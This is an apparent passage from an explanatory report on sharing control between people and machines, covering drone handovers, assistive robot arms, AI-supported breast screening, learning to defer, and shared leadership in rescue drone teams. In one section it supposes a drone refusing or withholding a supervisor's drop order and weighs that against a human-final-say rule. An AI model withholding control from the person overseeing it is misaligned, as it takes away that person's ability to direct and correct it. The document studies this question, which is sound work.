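Banik and Hovakimyan tested the method on a simulated quadrotor, a small drone with four rotors, which had to descend from a hover to a target height. A second controller stood in for the person. It reached the target faster than the machine's controller but used more effort. The researchers also gave the algorithm preset values of p, which were 0.3 at the start, 0.7 during the main descent and 0.4 near the end.

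Over 1,000 simulated runs, Flip-Team had an average cost of 40.5, compared with 43.2 when the simulated person was always in control and 45.6 when the machine was. These are improvements of about 6 and 11 per cent. The paper's conclusion claims 35 and 47 per cent, which its results do not support. A simpler rule, which gave the person control whenever the drone was too far from its target, did worst, at 55.3, because it ignored the cost of switching and the chance that the person would not take over. This finding is more interesting because the rule sounds sensible and is easy to build.

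The test falls far short of showing that the method would work with people. The descent lasted three seconds, and control changed hands 1.8 times on average. Drivers in the takeover studies needed almost three seconds on average just to respond to a demand to take over. The results also seem inconsistent with the theory. Banik and Hovakimyan describe the person as overriding alone from early in the descent, when p was 0.3, although the threshold of 0.6 should rule that out.

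### Errors in the model of the user

Flip-Team assumes that the person and the machine want the same thing and that both know what it is. This is reasonable for a drone with a set target height, but not for a robot arm that may have misjudged which cup the user wants. If the arm has the wrong goal, the calculation of who should be in control is also wrong, because it counts progress towards the wrong cup as excellent performance.

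The robot can also assign a high probability to the wrong goal when the user wants something that is not on its list. Suppose the user wants a spoon lying near the left cup, but the list includes only the cups. The cups' probabilities must still add up to 100 per cent, so a movement towards the spoon makes the left cup seem likely, and the robot moves the hand there. One remedy is to return full control to the user when none of the listed goals explains their movements well.

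A tremor makes each movement of the joystick less informative. If a user with a tremor is only 1.5 times as likely to move left when they want the left cup as when they want the other one, the probability that they want the left cup should be 60 per cent and the weight 0.2, instead of the 80 per cent and 0.6 in the example. Software whose model comes from students with steady hands would then take three times as much control as the evidence justifies, and a user with a tremor would find its mistakes hardest to correct.

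Users also change how they steer when they get help. Javdani and colleagues assumed that people ignore the assistance when they choose their commands, but some of their participants plainly did not. Dragan and Srinivasa found that people moved less precisely when the robot helped aggressively, which made it harder for the robot to predict the goal from their movements.

Flip-Team has a similar problem in estimating p. Banik and Hovakimyan propose counting how often the person overrides the machine while it is in control and has not asked for a handover. But an attentive person who sees nothing wrong will not override either. If the machine works well for an hour, the estimate falls towards zero, and the system may classify an alert operator as inattentive. To tell alert operators from inattentive ones, it would have to count only the moments when an override would have been worthwhile.

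### Who answers for a spilled cup

None of these researchers discusses who should be responsible if the hand knocks over a cup of hot tea. Under the blending rule, the user and the robot act together, but the software changes their shares of control according to its confidence about the goal. The user can influence the weight only indirectly, by steering differently. When the weight is 0.97, the consistency rule would assign little responsibility for where the hand goes to the user and most of it to whoever chose the rule for setting the weight.

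Designers can give the user more authority. Dragan and Srinivasa mention that the weight could depend on a switch that the user operates, which would make the automation adaptable instead of adaptive. The user would then be allowed to stop the help and would bear a fair share of responsibility for leaving it on, provided they can reach the switch in time. Flip-Team gives the person the right to override at any moment, but if a slow interface lowers p to 0.3, seven attempts in ten fail. That operator has the authority to intervene but often lacks the ability, so blaming them for the result would break the rule.

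## Breast screening: deciding which cases the machine reads

A breast-screening programme handles thousands of separate examinations, so it can divide the work between radiologists (doctors who interpret medical images) and software differently for each one. A robot arm and its user, by contrast, work on the same movement together. A large Swedish trial tested one way of dividing the screening work, using a computer's estimate of risk to decide whether one or two radiologists read the images.

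### Two radiologists for every woman

The Swedish programme invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every 18 to 24 months. A radiologist checks the images for signs of cancer, and the programme either clears the woman or recalls her for more tests. European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists read every examination. Difficult cases go to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists review the images again and decide together.

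A second reader finds cancers that the first one misses. In *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a study of more than 250,000 Danish mammograms, first readers alone caught 63.7 per cent of the cancers found at screening or within about two years afterwards. This share, called sensitivity, rose to 73.9 per cent with double reading.

Double reading takes a lot of work for each extra cancer it finds, because very few of the women screened have cancer. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite an estimate that it finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. At that rate, a programme needs about 2,300 additional readings to find one more cancer, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

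### What the risk score decided

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, used a commercial program called Transpara, which gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Its makers calibrated it to give each score to about a tenth of examinations. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the images if the score was 8 or higher. Radiologists could see the score from the start but had to read the images before turning on the marks.

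Lång and colleagues reported how cancers were spread across the scores in the first 40,000 women screened this way. Radiologists found six cancers in the 30,464 examinations with scores of 1 to 7 (about one in 5,000), 30 in the 6,351 with scores of 8 or 9, and 208 in the 2,875 with a score of 10 (about one in 14). Because the radiologists knew the scores, these counts partly reflect how hard they looked. The counts also leave out any cancer that everyone overlooked in a low-scoring image.

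Between April 2021 and December 2022, a computer randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in south-west Sweden to this procedure or to standard double reading. Only 172 women opted out. The women did not know which group they were in, but the radiologists did. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's images to read. This made it harder for the radiologists keenest on the software to read most of the cases that used it.

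### More cancers from fewer readings

The table combines screening results from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, with follow-up results from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. The interval cancer counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

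| | With the software | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives (recalled, no cancer) | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists using the software found 29 per cent more cancers, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. They recalled 83 more women, 76 of whom had cancer. They also did 44 per cent fewer readings, which would save about 970 hours at the 50 examinations an hour that Lång and colleagues assume. Nobody in the trial measured the reading time.

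The trial introduced the score, the marks and a different number of readers together, so its results cannot show how much each contributed. Some of the saving might be possible without the marks, and some of the additional cancers might have been found if two radiologists had used the marks on every image.

Some cancers would never have caused harm in a woman's lifetime, so detecting more is not always better. Low-grade cancers in situ, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue, are the most likely to be harmless in this way. Hernström and colleagues found 68 in situ cancers with the software and 45 without it, but the number of lowest-grade ductal cancers, ductal being the common in situ type, was the same in both groups. Most of the other additional cancers were small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes.

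### Cancers that appeared between screenings

The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which are missed at screening and diagnosed before the next round. They tend to be more aggressive. The researchers decided beforehand to accept the new procedure if it led to at most 20 per cent more interval cancers than double reading.

Gommers and colleagues found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, or 12 per cent fewer. The uncertainty range ran from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more, so the procedure passed the test, but the result did not show that it prevents interval cancers. The title of Lund University's announcement includes "Fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the count, but a difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance.

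The cancers in the table add up to 420 in the software group and 355 in the other group. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, and chance could explain only part of the gap of 65. The rest were presumably cancers that would not have been found within two years without the software. Some would have been found at the next screening, when they would have been larger, and some might never have caused trouble. Both kinds are counted as successes in the software group's higher sensitivity.

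Later rounds should help to separate them. If the software mainly finds cancers earlier, women who had it in one round should have fewer cancers in the next. Lång and colleagues expected that the extra detection might level off in this way after the first use of a more sensitive method.

### The decisions that radiologists kept

In MASAI, the software determined how many radiologists read each examination but could not clear or recall anyone. The researchers fixed the score threshold for a second reading in advance, so neither the software nor the radiologists could change it for a particular woman. Radiologists could involve colleagues by sending a case to a consensus meeting, but could not skip the second reading of an examination that scored 10. When the software failed to produce a score, the examination went to standard double reading.

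The radiologists' final say made a large difference to the number of false positives. The software flagged the riskiest 1 per cent or so of examinations, and the researchers told radiologists to recall these women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. In the first 40,000 women, it flagged 490. Radiologists recalled 189 of them, and 136 had cancer. Recalling all 490 automatically could have produced as many as 354 false positives instead of 53.

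The software also gave radiologists a strong hint even when they formally decided alone. The researchers deliberately showed them its risk score, hoping to create what Hernström and colleagues call a "beneficial bias". The score was meant to make radiologists slower to recall a woman over something doubtful in a low-risk image and look harder at a high-risk one.

Other programmes have tried different divisions:

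- **Third reader.** In a Swedish study called ScreenTrustCAD, the software could send an image to the consensus meeting even if both radiologists had passed it, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.
- **Replacement for one radiologist.** *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, reports that in the same study one radiologist and the software found 4 per cent more cancers than two radiologists. The software alone found 2 per cent fewer. Both results met the study's standard for being no worse than double reading.
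- **Sole reader of low-risk images.** In a Spanish trial of 31,301 women, described on cancer.fr, the software cleared low-risk examinations by itself and radiologists read the rest twice with its help. Every examination also had standard double reading in parallel, so nobody depended on the software alone. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* reports over 60 per cent less work, over 15 per cent more cancers found and about 14 per cent more recalls.
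- **Optional help.** In a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the software. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives detection rates of 6.7 per 1,000 with it and 5.7 without. Because radiologists made the choice, the two sets of women may have differed in other ways.

Many Swedish regions have begun using software to support screening, according to Lund University. Britain is testing it first. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the health service has begun recruiting for a study called EDITH and will invite nearly 700,000 women.

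### When to pass a case to a person

The Spanish trial is an example of deferral, in which a model decides some cases and passes the others to a person. There is a general rule for which cases to pass. The model should defer when

person's expected error + cost of the person's time < model's expected error

for that kind of case. The cost of time has to be in the same unit as the errors, so a programme must decide how much work it would do to avoid one mistake.

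Suppose there are 1,000 cases, of which 800 are clear and 200 are unclear. The table shows how many each party would get right.

| | Model | Person | Better reader for each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 clear cases | 720 (90%) | 680 (85%) | 720 |
| 200 unclear cases | 120 (60%) | 160 (80%) | 160 |
| All 1,000 cases | 840 (84%) | 840 (84%) | 880 (88%) |

The person and the model are each right 84 per cent of the time alone. If the model reads the clear cases and the person reads the unclear ones, accuracy rises to 88 per cent, and the person reads only 200 cases. This is complementarity, in which a person and a machine together do better than either does alone.

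On the unclear cases, the person's error rate is 20 percentage points lower than the model's, so the person prevents one error on average for every five cases the model passes on. At 50 readings an hour, those five cases take six minutes. Deferring is worthwhile if the programme values avoiding an error more than six minutes of a radiologist's time. On the clear cases, the person makes more errors than the model, so deferring would be a mistake even if it took no time.

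A model that defers whenever it is unsure does not follow this rule, because it ignores whether the person would do any better. Both may misread a badly blurred image, for example. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, therefore train two functions together, a classifier that predicts the answer and a rejector that decides whether the classifier or the expert should give it.

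In effect, "pass it to the expert" becomes one more possible answer, so for a mammogram the classifier would choose between "clear", "recall" and "pass it on". Each answer has a penalty on each training example. The penalty for passing an example on reflects only the expert's time if the expert got it right, and includes an error as well if the expert got it wrong. Training therefore requires a record of what the expert said about the same images. It can also focus on the cases the classifier will keep, since the classifier's mistakes on the others no longer matter.

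A missed cancer is also a much more serious error than a false alarm. Software that cleared every woman would be right more than 99 per cent of the time but would find no cancers. Before applying the rule, a screening programme has to decide how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one missed cancer, which is a medical and political judgement.

MASAI applied the same reasoning more loosely. Its score estimated how likely a woman was to have cancer, not whether a radiologist or the software would be more accurate. A radiologist read every examination, and the software decided only which ones got a second reading, choosing the 7 per cent where a second reader was most likely to find cancer.

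### When the cases cannot be told apart

The gain in the example depends entirely on telling the clear cases from the unclear ones. If nobody can do this and the model passes 200 cases to the person at random, about 160 of them will be clear and 40 unclear, and the person will get 136 and 32 of them right. The model keeps 640 clear cases and 160 unclear ones, and gets 576 and 96 right. Together they get 840 right, the same as either would alone.

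Imperfect sorting gives part of the gain. If a share q of each kind goes to the right reader, the number of correct answers is

800 + 80q

With perfect sorting, q is 1 and the total is 880. With q at 0.75, the total is 860, so the pair gets half of the possible gain. If q is below 0.5, the sorting is worse than random and the pair does worse than either party alone.

The rule also treats the person's error rate as fixed, although the routing may change it. A radiologist who reads only difficult images could tire or, with practice, improve. In MASAI, low-risk images yielded one cancer per 5,000 readings. A radiologist who read that many in a year would expect to find only one, and it is hard to keep looking carefully for something so rare.

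### Why pairs often do worse than the better partner

In many workplaces nobody sorts the cases. The machine advises on every one and the person decides. Suppose the machine is right 90 per cent of the time and the person 80 per cent, on questions with two possible answers. When they disagree, the person cannot tell which answer is right and picks at random. Together they will be right 85 per cent of the time, which is better than the person alone but worse than the machine alone.

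Experiments have found roughly the same thing. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

Results varied widely around the average. Combinations lost the most on decision tasks and did significantly better on tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images. They gained when the person alone was better than the machine alone, and lost when the machine was better. This is likely because people who know a task well can also judge when to ignore the machine, while people who are worse at the task than the machine have little basis for correcting it.

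Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, such as chatbots, using 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35.

People gained more from AI when the machine alone was stronger than the person alone. This does not contradict the 2024 result, because a weak performer can improve a lot with a strong machine's help even if the pair still does worse than the machine alone. Combinations also did better, on both comparisons, when the person and the machine handled different parts of the task. This fits the worked example, but it is weak evidence because the researchers tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work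 may differ in other ways.

The main comparison's finding of a loss rests on a small part of the evidence, because only 54 of the experiments measured the AI working alone. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduced the loss to 0.20. The comparison also slightly favours the single performer, because its standard is the higher of two measured scores, which may be high by luck.

AI agents did nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction for the 2026 analysis. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. They included only peer-reviewed studies, which take time to publish, so the results provide little evidence about the latest models.

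The MASAI result is evidence that radiologists work better with software than without it. The trial cannot show complementarity, because it had no group whose images the software read alone. ScreenTrustCAD comes closer to showing it, since one radiologist with the software found slightly more cancers than the software alone. But a method can also find more cancers by recalling more women, so the number of cancers found is not enough to show which method is better.

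### Over-reliance and lost skill

Showing radiologists the score could backfire when the score is wrong. If the software gives a cancer a low score, only one radiologist reads the mammogram, and that radiologist may read it less carefully because they expect to find nothing.

Experiments suggest that wrong advice from a machine can mislead even very experienced radiologists. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists were right about 80 per cent of the time, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right about 45 per cent of the time and inexperienced ones about 20 per cent. The suggestions were wrong far more often than a good screening system's would be, and the radiologists knew that no patient's health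 was at stake.

MASAI found little sign of such harm. False positives hardly increased, and interval cancers did not become more common. Radiologists did find fewer invasive lobular cancers, which can look subtle on a mammogram, when they used the software (31 against 40 without it). This deserves watching, but the difference could be due to chance, and Hernström and colleagues mention earlier data that do not suggest the software gives such cancers low scores.

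The trial's radiologists were also mostly very experienced, and only those with more than two years' experience could read images alone. Radiologists may also rely on the software more over time. The software group had found 20 per cent more cancers than the other group after 80,000 women, and 29 per cent more by the end. Hernström and colleagues think radiologists may have learned to trust the software as they saw its suggestions confirmed. Lång and colleagues warn that this trust could become over-reliance once studies have found the method safe.

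Relying on software may also weaken the skills people need to work without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, lists colonoscopy and breast screening as the areas with the strongest evidence that AI helps. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that doctors in four Polish centres performed without AI before and after the centres introduced it for other patients. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

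The comparison was not randomised, so the patients may have differed, or the doctors may have been busier in the later period. The study also covered only about three months on each side of the change. But a loss of about a fifth is large enough to worry about, and it matters for screening because radiologists sometimes have to work without the software. In MASAI, the software gave no score for 368 women, so two radiologists had to read their images without it.

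Double reading may also help to train radiologists. In southern Sweden, the second reader can see the first reader's assessment, so juniors can compare their judgement with a colleague's on ordinary images. If software removes most second readings, a programme may have to provide this practice deliberately, much as the trauma unit let residents lead on routine cases to prepare them for serious ones. Sending a random sample of low-risk images to two readers would provide it, and would also let the programme measure how often a single reader given a reassuring score misses something.

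### Who answers for a missed cancer

Lång and colleagues give a legal reason as well as a medical one for leaving the final decision to radiologists. Doing so meets existing requirements about who is responsible for a diagnosis, whereas using software as the only reader raises unresolved legal and ethical questions.

Suppose a single radiologist clears a woman with a score of 3, and she develops a cancer that was faintly visible in the image. The radiologist had the image and the authority to recall her. But the programme had decided that one reader was enough, and had told that reader to expect a healthy woman. Under the consistency rule, whoever set the threshold should bear some of the responsibility, because one reader is less able to find cancer than two.

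When software clears an image without a radiologist, only the programme and the maker are left to answer for the result, and both know in advance that the software will clear some images that contain cancer. Software updates can change how many cancers it misses even if the threshold stays the same, and Lång and colleagues say that any programme using such software needs to monitor its performance. A programme that publishes how many cancers it expects to miss, and keeps checking the actual number against that figure, gives patients and courts something more useful to judge than the last person who looked at the screen.

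## Drone teams in which people and machines trade the lead

Rescuers looking for someone in a river can't settle every decision in advance, because their best next step depends on what they find. *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) discusses drones that search for a victim with their own cameras and might then drop a flotation device. (MAPE-K is a standard design for software that adjusts itself.) The device could get in the way of a boat crew that is about to pull the victim out. The crew knows how it intends to bring the victim aboard, though the drone may have the best view.

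Engineers usually decide in advance who leads a team of people and drones. CPS-VO's project description *Influencing Human Robot Teams* calls this practice a key barrier to fluent teamwork, because people in successful teams take, give up and share the lead as the work changes. Researchers at Virginia Tech won a four-year grant from the US National Science Foundation to study whether people and drones can do the same in search and rescue, using a theory of how leaders emerge among people.

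### How a claim becomes a lead

In *Who Will Lead and Who Will Follow?*, DeRue and Ashford (2010) describe how people become leaders, with or without the title, through claiming and granting. A claim is anything a person does to assert that they are leading or following, and a grant is anything they do to give one of those roles to someone else. Claiming and granting also shift the lead in project teams.

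People sometimes claim leadership bluntly, as when the basketball player LeBron James, then a nineteen-year-old rookie, told reporters that he was the leader of his new team. More often, they claim it indirectly, by sitting at the head of the table or mentioning that they know the boss. A member who never takes the initiative is in effect claiming to follow. Colleagues can also grant leadership before anyone claims it, by starting to turn to someone who hasn't asked to lead.

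A claim to lead has little effect until others respond to it. A stable lead forms only when a person sees themselves as the leader, the others treat them as the leader, and the wider organisation recognises them in that role. People tend to make more and stronger claims when others accept their earlier ones, and to stop when nobody responds.

Trouble arises when members disagree about whether a group can have more than one leader. Suppose an engineer who believes in a single leader claims the lead, and a designer who believes in sharing it agrees. Later the designer claims the lead on something else. She thinks this is normal, but the engineer wonders why she won't follow him. If she leads first, he may follow so completely that she wonders why he has stopped contributing.

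DeRue and Ashford expect people to grant a claim more readily when it is clear, visible and credible, and when the same people have exchanged claims and grants before. They also warn that people can easily misunderstand claims in groups that work only remotely. Drone operators are in that position, because they know the drone mainly through a screen.

The 2010 article offers propositions without data, but other researchers have since tested parts of it. Marchiondo, Myers and Kopelman (2015), in *The Relational Nature of Leadership Identity Construction*, showed people videos of animated characters working in a team. Viewers rated a character more highly as a leader when a teammate accepted that character's claim to lead. In *Stepping into the Breach*, a study of 367 people, the leader's behaviour affected whether followers granted the lead or claimed it themselves, partly by changing how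 much they trusted the leader. These findings support the idea that leaders depend on others granting them the lead, but they don't show that the lead goes to whoever is best placed to hold it, which a rescue team needs.

### From human teams to drones

*Engineering Shared Leadership for Human and Autonomy Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (More, 2025), a Virginia Tech doctoral dissertation, reports a literature review and two experiments. From the review, More concluded that people decide whom to follow based on trust and on how competently others have performed. More also identified the two most influential mechanisms in shared leadership as decentralisation, which spreads decision-making authority among several members, and mutual influence, in which members both lead and follow one another.

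*Exploratory Literature Review on Shared Leadership to Aid Collaboration and Function Allocation*, from the same project, covers 30 articles, nearly all about human teams. Fifteen reported a link between mutual influence and results such as team performance, ten reported one for decentralisation, and fewer did so for styles of leadership. The review acknowledges that these counts partly reflect how often researchers have studied each mechanism, so they are weak evidence that mutual influence and decentralisation work best.

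The mechanisms also change when engineers build them into machines. The review suggests that a system could keep measuring everyone's performance and reassign roles based on it, or that drones could make certain decisions within limits that people set beforehand. Neither requires anyone to claim or grant the lead. In the first, the measuring software holds the change authority, and in the second, the designer has used it before the mission starts. Mutual influence carries over to machines better, since a drone can offer a suggestion without waiting for an instruction and a person can accept or reject it.

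### Whom people let lead

In More's first experiment, participants used several drones to do a series of object-recognition tasks in a simulated search and rescue. More tracked how each participant's trust in each drone and opinion of its competence changed from task to task, and which drones the participant chose as leader.

More pooled all the participants and found, using logistic regression, that competence predicted whom people let lead. Logistic regression estimates how the odds of a yes-or-no outcome change with another quantity. If, for illustration, the odds of choosing a drone as leader doubled with each extra point on a competence scale, a drone with an even chance of being chosen would have a 67 per cent chance with one more point and an 80 per cent chance with two.

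More then modelled participants individually, treating each person's choices as a network of links that form and disappear over time. In this model, trust helped to predict the choice, but its effect varied between people and depended on their experience with the drones. A designer could therefore help almost any operator by showing each drone's record of correct identifications, but could not assume that two operators with the same level of trust would make the same choice.

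These results are correlations and do not establish causation. The same people rated the drones and chose among them, so someone who had already picked a drone may have rated it more highly to justify the choice. The ratings also measure perceived competence, which may differ from actual competence.

That difference matters if designers use people's opinions to set a machine's authority. *Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling* (2023) proposes that search-and-rescue robots estimate a teammate's trust from the timing of team communications and keep their autonomy in line with it, to avoid surprising people. But the consistency rule ties authority to ability, and trust is only a rough guide to ability. A robot would receive too much autonomy if its reputation were undeserved, or too little if it were capable but had made a bad mistake early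 on.

### Shared against centralised leadership

More's second experiment compared shared leadership with the traditional arrangement, in which authority stays fixed. Teams performed better when they shared the lead. On a questionnaire that More adapted from ones for human teams, participants also reported more collaboration and more deference to expertise. Over time, when one party claimed the lead, the other came to grant it. Trust affected how quickly this pattern developed, but participants ended up with the same pattern.

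More's abstract does not give the number of participants or the size of the advantage, and it does not describe how a drone claimed the lead. The last omission matters because DeRue and Ashford's theory predicts that the form of a claim affects the response. A drone that displays "I have the clearest view, follow my identification" claims the lead in a different way from one that flies off towards something.

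The abstract also doesn't specify who held the lead in the centralised condition. Suppose it was the participant, who recognises 70 per cent of objects, while the best drone recognises 85 per cent. If the lead passed to the drone for a random half of the objects, the team would get 77.5 per cent right:

(70 + 85) ÷ 2 = 77.5

Sharing would beat the centralised team by 7.5 points, although letting the drone make every decision would have been better still. An experiment would also need a condition in which the strongest member leads throughout to show that moving the lead is useful in itself, because pairs of people and machines often do worse than the better partner alone.

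More concludes that leadership that emerges through experience can produce better results than a hierarchy set in advance. The experiment supports this for object recognition in a simulation. No lives were at risk there, so letting a drone lead had little consequence. Real rescuers might be slower to give a drone the lead or might want to take it back sooner.

The pattern that participants settled into also carries a risk. DeRue and Ashford expect a history of successful claims and grants to make the exchange "more habituated and mindless", especially where conditions stay the same. Suppose a drone's thermal camera finds people reliably at night, when a warm body stands out against cold ground. By the next afternoon the sun has heated the rocks, and the camera is much less useful. An operator who has granted the drone's claims all night may go on granting them because of its good record,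 which would give the drone more authority than its ability justifies.

### When software decides that a person needs help

A person supervising several vehicles may have no attention to spare for considering a claim. In adaptive automation, the software changes its share of the work without negotiation. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser tested this in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (2009) with 16 young adults, who each supervised one simulated aircraft and one simulated ground vehicle on five-minute military reconnaissance missions.

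Participants had six seconds to identify each target the aircraft found, and had to decide whether the ground vehicle should drive around an obstacle or carry on. They also answered radio messages that used their call sign, and watched a map for icons that changed position. In the manual condition, they did all this alone. In the static condition, software took over identifying targets halfway through every mission. In the adaptive condition, it did so only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the first four changes on the map. A message announced the switch, and the software kept the task until the mission ended.

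In the second half of the missions, participants noticed 22.6 per cent of the changes without automation, 42.9 per cent with static automation and 57.8 per cent with adaptive automation. They also reported the lowest workload with adaptive automation. Both kinds of automation roughly doubled participants' accuracy on questions about the situation, such as whether enemy troops were in a particular sector. The difference in accuracy between the two kinds could have been due to chance.

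This looks like good evidence for letting the software choose its moment, but the software hardly ever chose to stay out. It took over in 60 of the 64 adaptive missions, so participants received almost the same treatment as in the static condition. Suppose they had noticed every single change in the other four missions. That would have raised the average by at most:

(4 ÷ 64) × (100 − 42.9) ≈ 3.6 percentage points

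The actual gap was 14.9 points. Something else must have produced most of it, possibly chance, since the experiment had only 16 participants. The experiment is much better evidence that a busy operator benefits from having software identify the targets than that software should decide when to do so.

Parasuraman and colleagues list other possible triggers. Software can respond to an event, such as an incoming weapon, but its designers must have foreseen the event, and it responds the same way whether or not the operator is coping. It can also respond to physical signs of strain, to a model that predicts when operators will struggle, or to several of these at once. A trigger based on performance follows the individual more closely but can wrongly suggest that they are struggling. An operator who ignores the map because she is studying a possible survivor gets the same poor score as one who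 is overwhelmed.

The experiment had no adaptable condition, in which participants could hand over the task themselves. Perceptronics Solutions (2007), in a report for the American military, describes delegation interfaces that let operators do this. Operators assign tasks to the automation when they choose, using a shared high-level language, much as a supervisor instructs a subordinate. The company thought such interfaces promising but found little research on people supervising several uncrewed vehicles.

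Without a direct comparison, the choice depends on whether it is worse to surprise the operator or to give her one more thing to do. One argument for the software comes from the trauma unit, where attending surgeons did not wait for a resident to ask for help. An operator who misses changes on a map may likewise not know she is missing them. However, an attending can look at the patient before stepping in, while the software in the experiment relied on a single score.

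As a compromise, the software can detect the problem and offer to take over, and the operator can accept or refuse. The HAVEit cars worked this way in ordinary driving. The offer is a claim, and accepting it is a grant. The operator keeps the authority to change who is in control, but the offer interrupts her when she is busiest.

### The case for keeping people in the lead

Some researchers accept machines doing more of the work but object to letting them lead. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)*, rank agents on six levels, from simple tools without AI to agents with personality and collaborative behaviour. Advanced agents may change operational goals during the work, but at every level people define the fundamental goals, make the critical decisions and have the final say.

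Gao and colleagues mention the concern that people could lose control of AI if they treat it as a teammate. They also cite findings that mixed teams could match teams of human non-experts but not human experts, and responded more slowly than human teams to unforeseen changes. Those findings date from 2017 and 2021, and AI has improved a great deal since, so they are a weak basis for a permanent rule.

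Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, give reasons that depend less on current performance. Their subject is mostly medical and assistive devices, such as robot arms. They argue that machines often lack common sense and a subtle understanding of human values, and that a human leader preserves accountability and can override the machine when something goes wrong. (Wei Xu co-wrote both papers, so they are not independent.)

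The human leader in this account sets objectives, makes strategic decisions and watches how the system behaves, but does not steer from moment to moment. Farhadi and colleagues also accept that the machine's share of the work can change during a task, either at the user's request or when an algorithm responds to the task or to signs of tiredness. A machine could therefore hold most of the control, and even shift some of it, without leading in their sense.

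### Whether a drone may refuse

The dispute looks smaller in the case of a rescue. Suppose a drone detects a person in the river and the boat is two minutes away. Under shared leadership, the drone claims the lead on the drop, and the supervisor grants or refuses it. Under human leadership, the drone changes its operational goal from searching to helping, and the supervisor makes the critical decision about the drop. In both cases the drone flies itself and a person can prevent the drop, so the two sides need not disagree about control.

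The two approaches would disagree if the supervisor ordered the drop while the drone's camera showed the boat directly underneath. In DeRue and Ashford's theory, anyone can decline to grant leadership to someone else, even to a person with formal authority, so a faithful copy of human shared leadership would let the drone refuse. Under the rule that people have the final say, the drone could warn the supervisor but would have to obey if she insisted. The dispute is about change authority, in particular whether a machine may withhold control from a person who asks for it. More's abstract does not indicate whether the drones in the experiments could withhold control.

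A Level 3 car normally checks that a driver who takes hold of the wheel is paying attention before it hands over control. The drone could similarly hold the drop, show the supervisor the picture of the boat and require her to confirm the order. This would delay her order without removing her authority, and both sides could probably accept it.

Engineering standards already separate authority that shifts during the work from the fixed limits around it, including people's ability to override the machine. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 361 requirements from 14 sources, including NASA and aviation standards, into six categories, one of which covers the shifts and another the limits. The researchers then tried the categories on 448 further requirements and could place 412 of them.

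Mavridou and colleagues also examined how the requirements apply when a person leads, when a robot leads and when they share the work. A single specification can evidently let a robot lead while a person keeps the power to override it. The requirements record what engineers and regulators ask for, which may not be what works best.

### Who answers for the drop

A drone can meet two of DeRue and Ashford's three conditions for a lead. A boat crew can treat it as the leader of the search, and the rescue service can endorse the arrangement. But the drones in these experiments did not meet the third condition, because they did not think of themselves as leaders. The crew may not care, as long as the directions are good. It matters more after the search, because thinking of oneself as a leader presumably includes expecting to answer for the result, and nobody can hold a drone to account.

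Keeping a person in the lead addresses this only if she has time to lead. Suppose a supervisor has six drones, and each claims the lead on something once every two minutes, so that a claim arrives every 20 seconds on average. If she needs 15 seconds to check each one, she spends three-quarters of her time on claims, and some have to wait when several arrive together. She would probably start granting them without checking. If a drone then drops a device on the boat crew, she will be on record as having approved it. By the consistency rule, she should not carry all of the responsibility, because she had more authority to refuse claims than ability to judge them.

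The rescue service could reduce supervisors' load by letting drones decide where to search and requiring a grant only for drops. Supervisors would then face fewer claims and could consider each one properly. The service would be responsible for choosing which decisions need a grant, and for any search that went wrong because no person was checking it.

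## Software agents: when to act and when to ask

A rescue supervisor who receives a request from a drone every 20 seconds cannot consider each one properly. AI agents, which take a series of actions toward a goal with some independence, cause the same problem in offices. An agent that asks about everything saves no work, but one that never asks will eventually do something its user would have forbidden. Around 2000, when agents were much simpler and most of their mistakes involved meetings, researchers were already studying when agents should ask.

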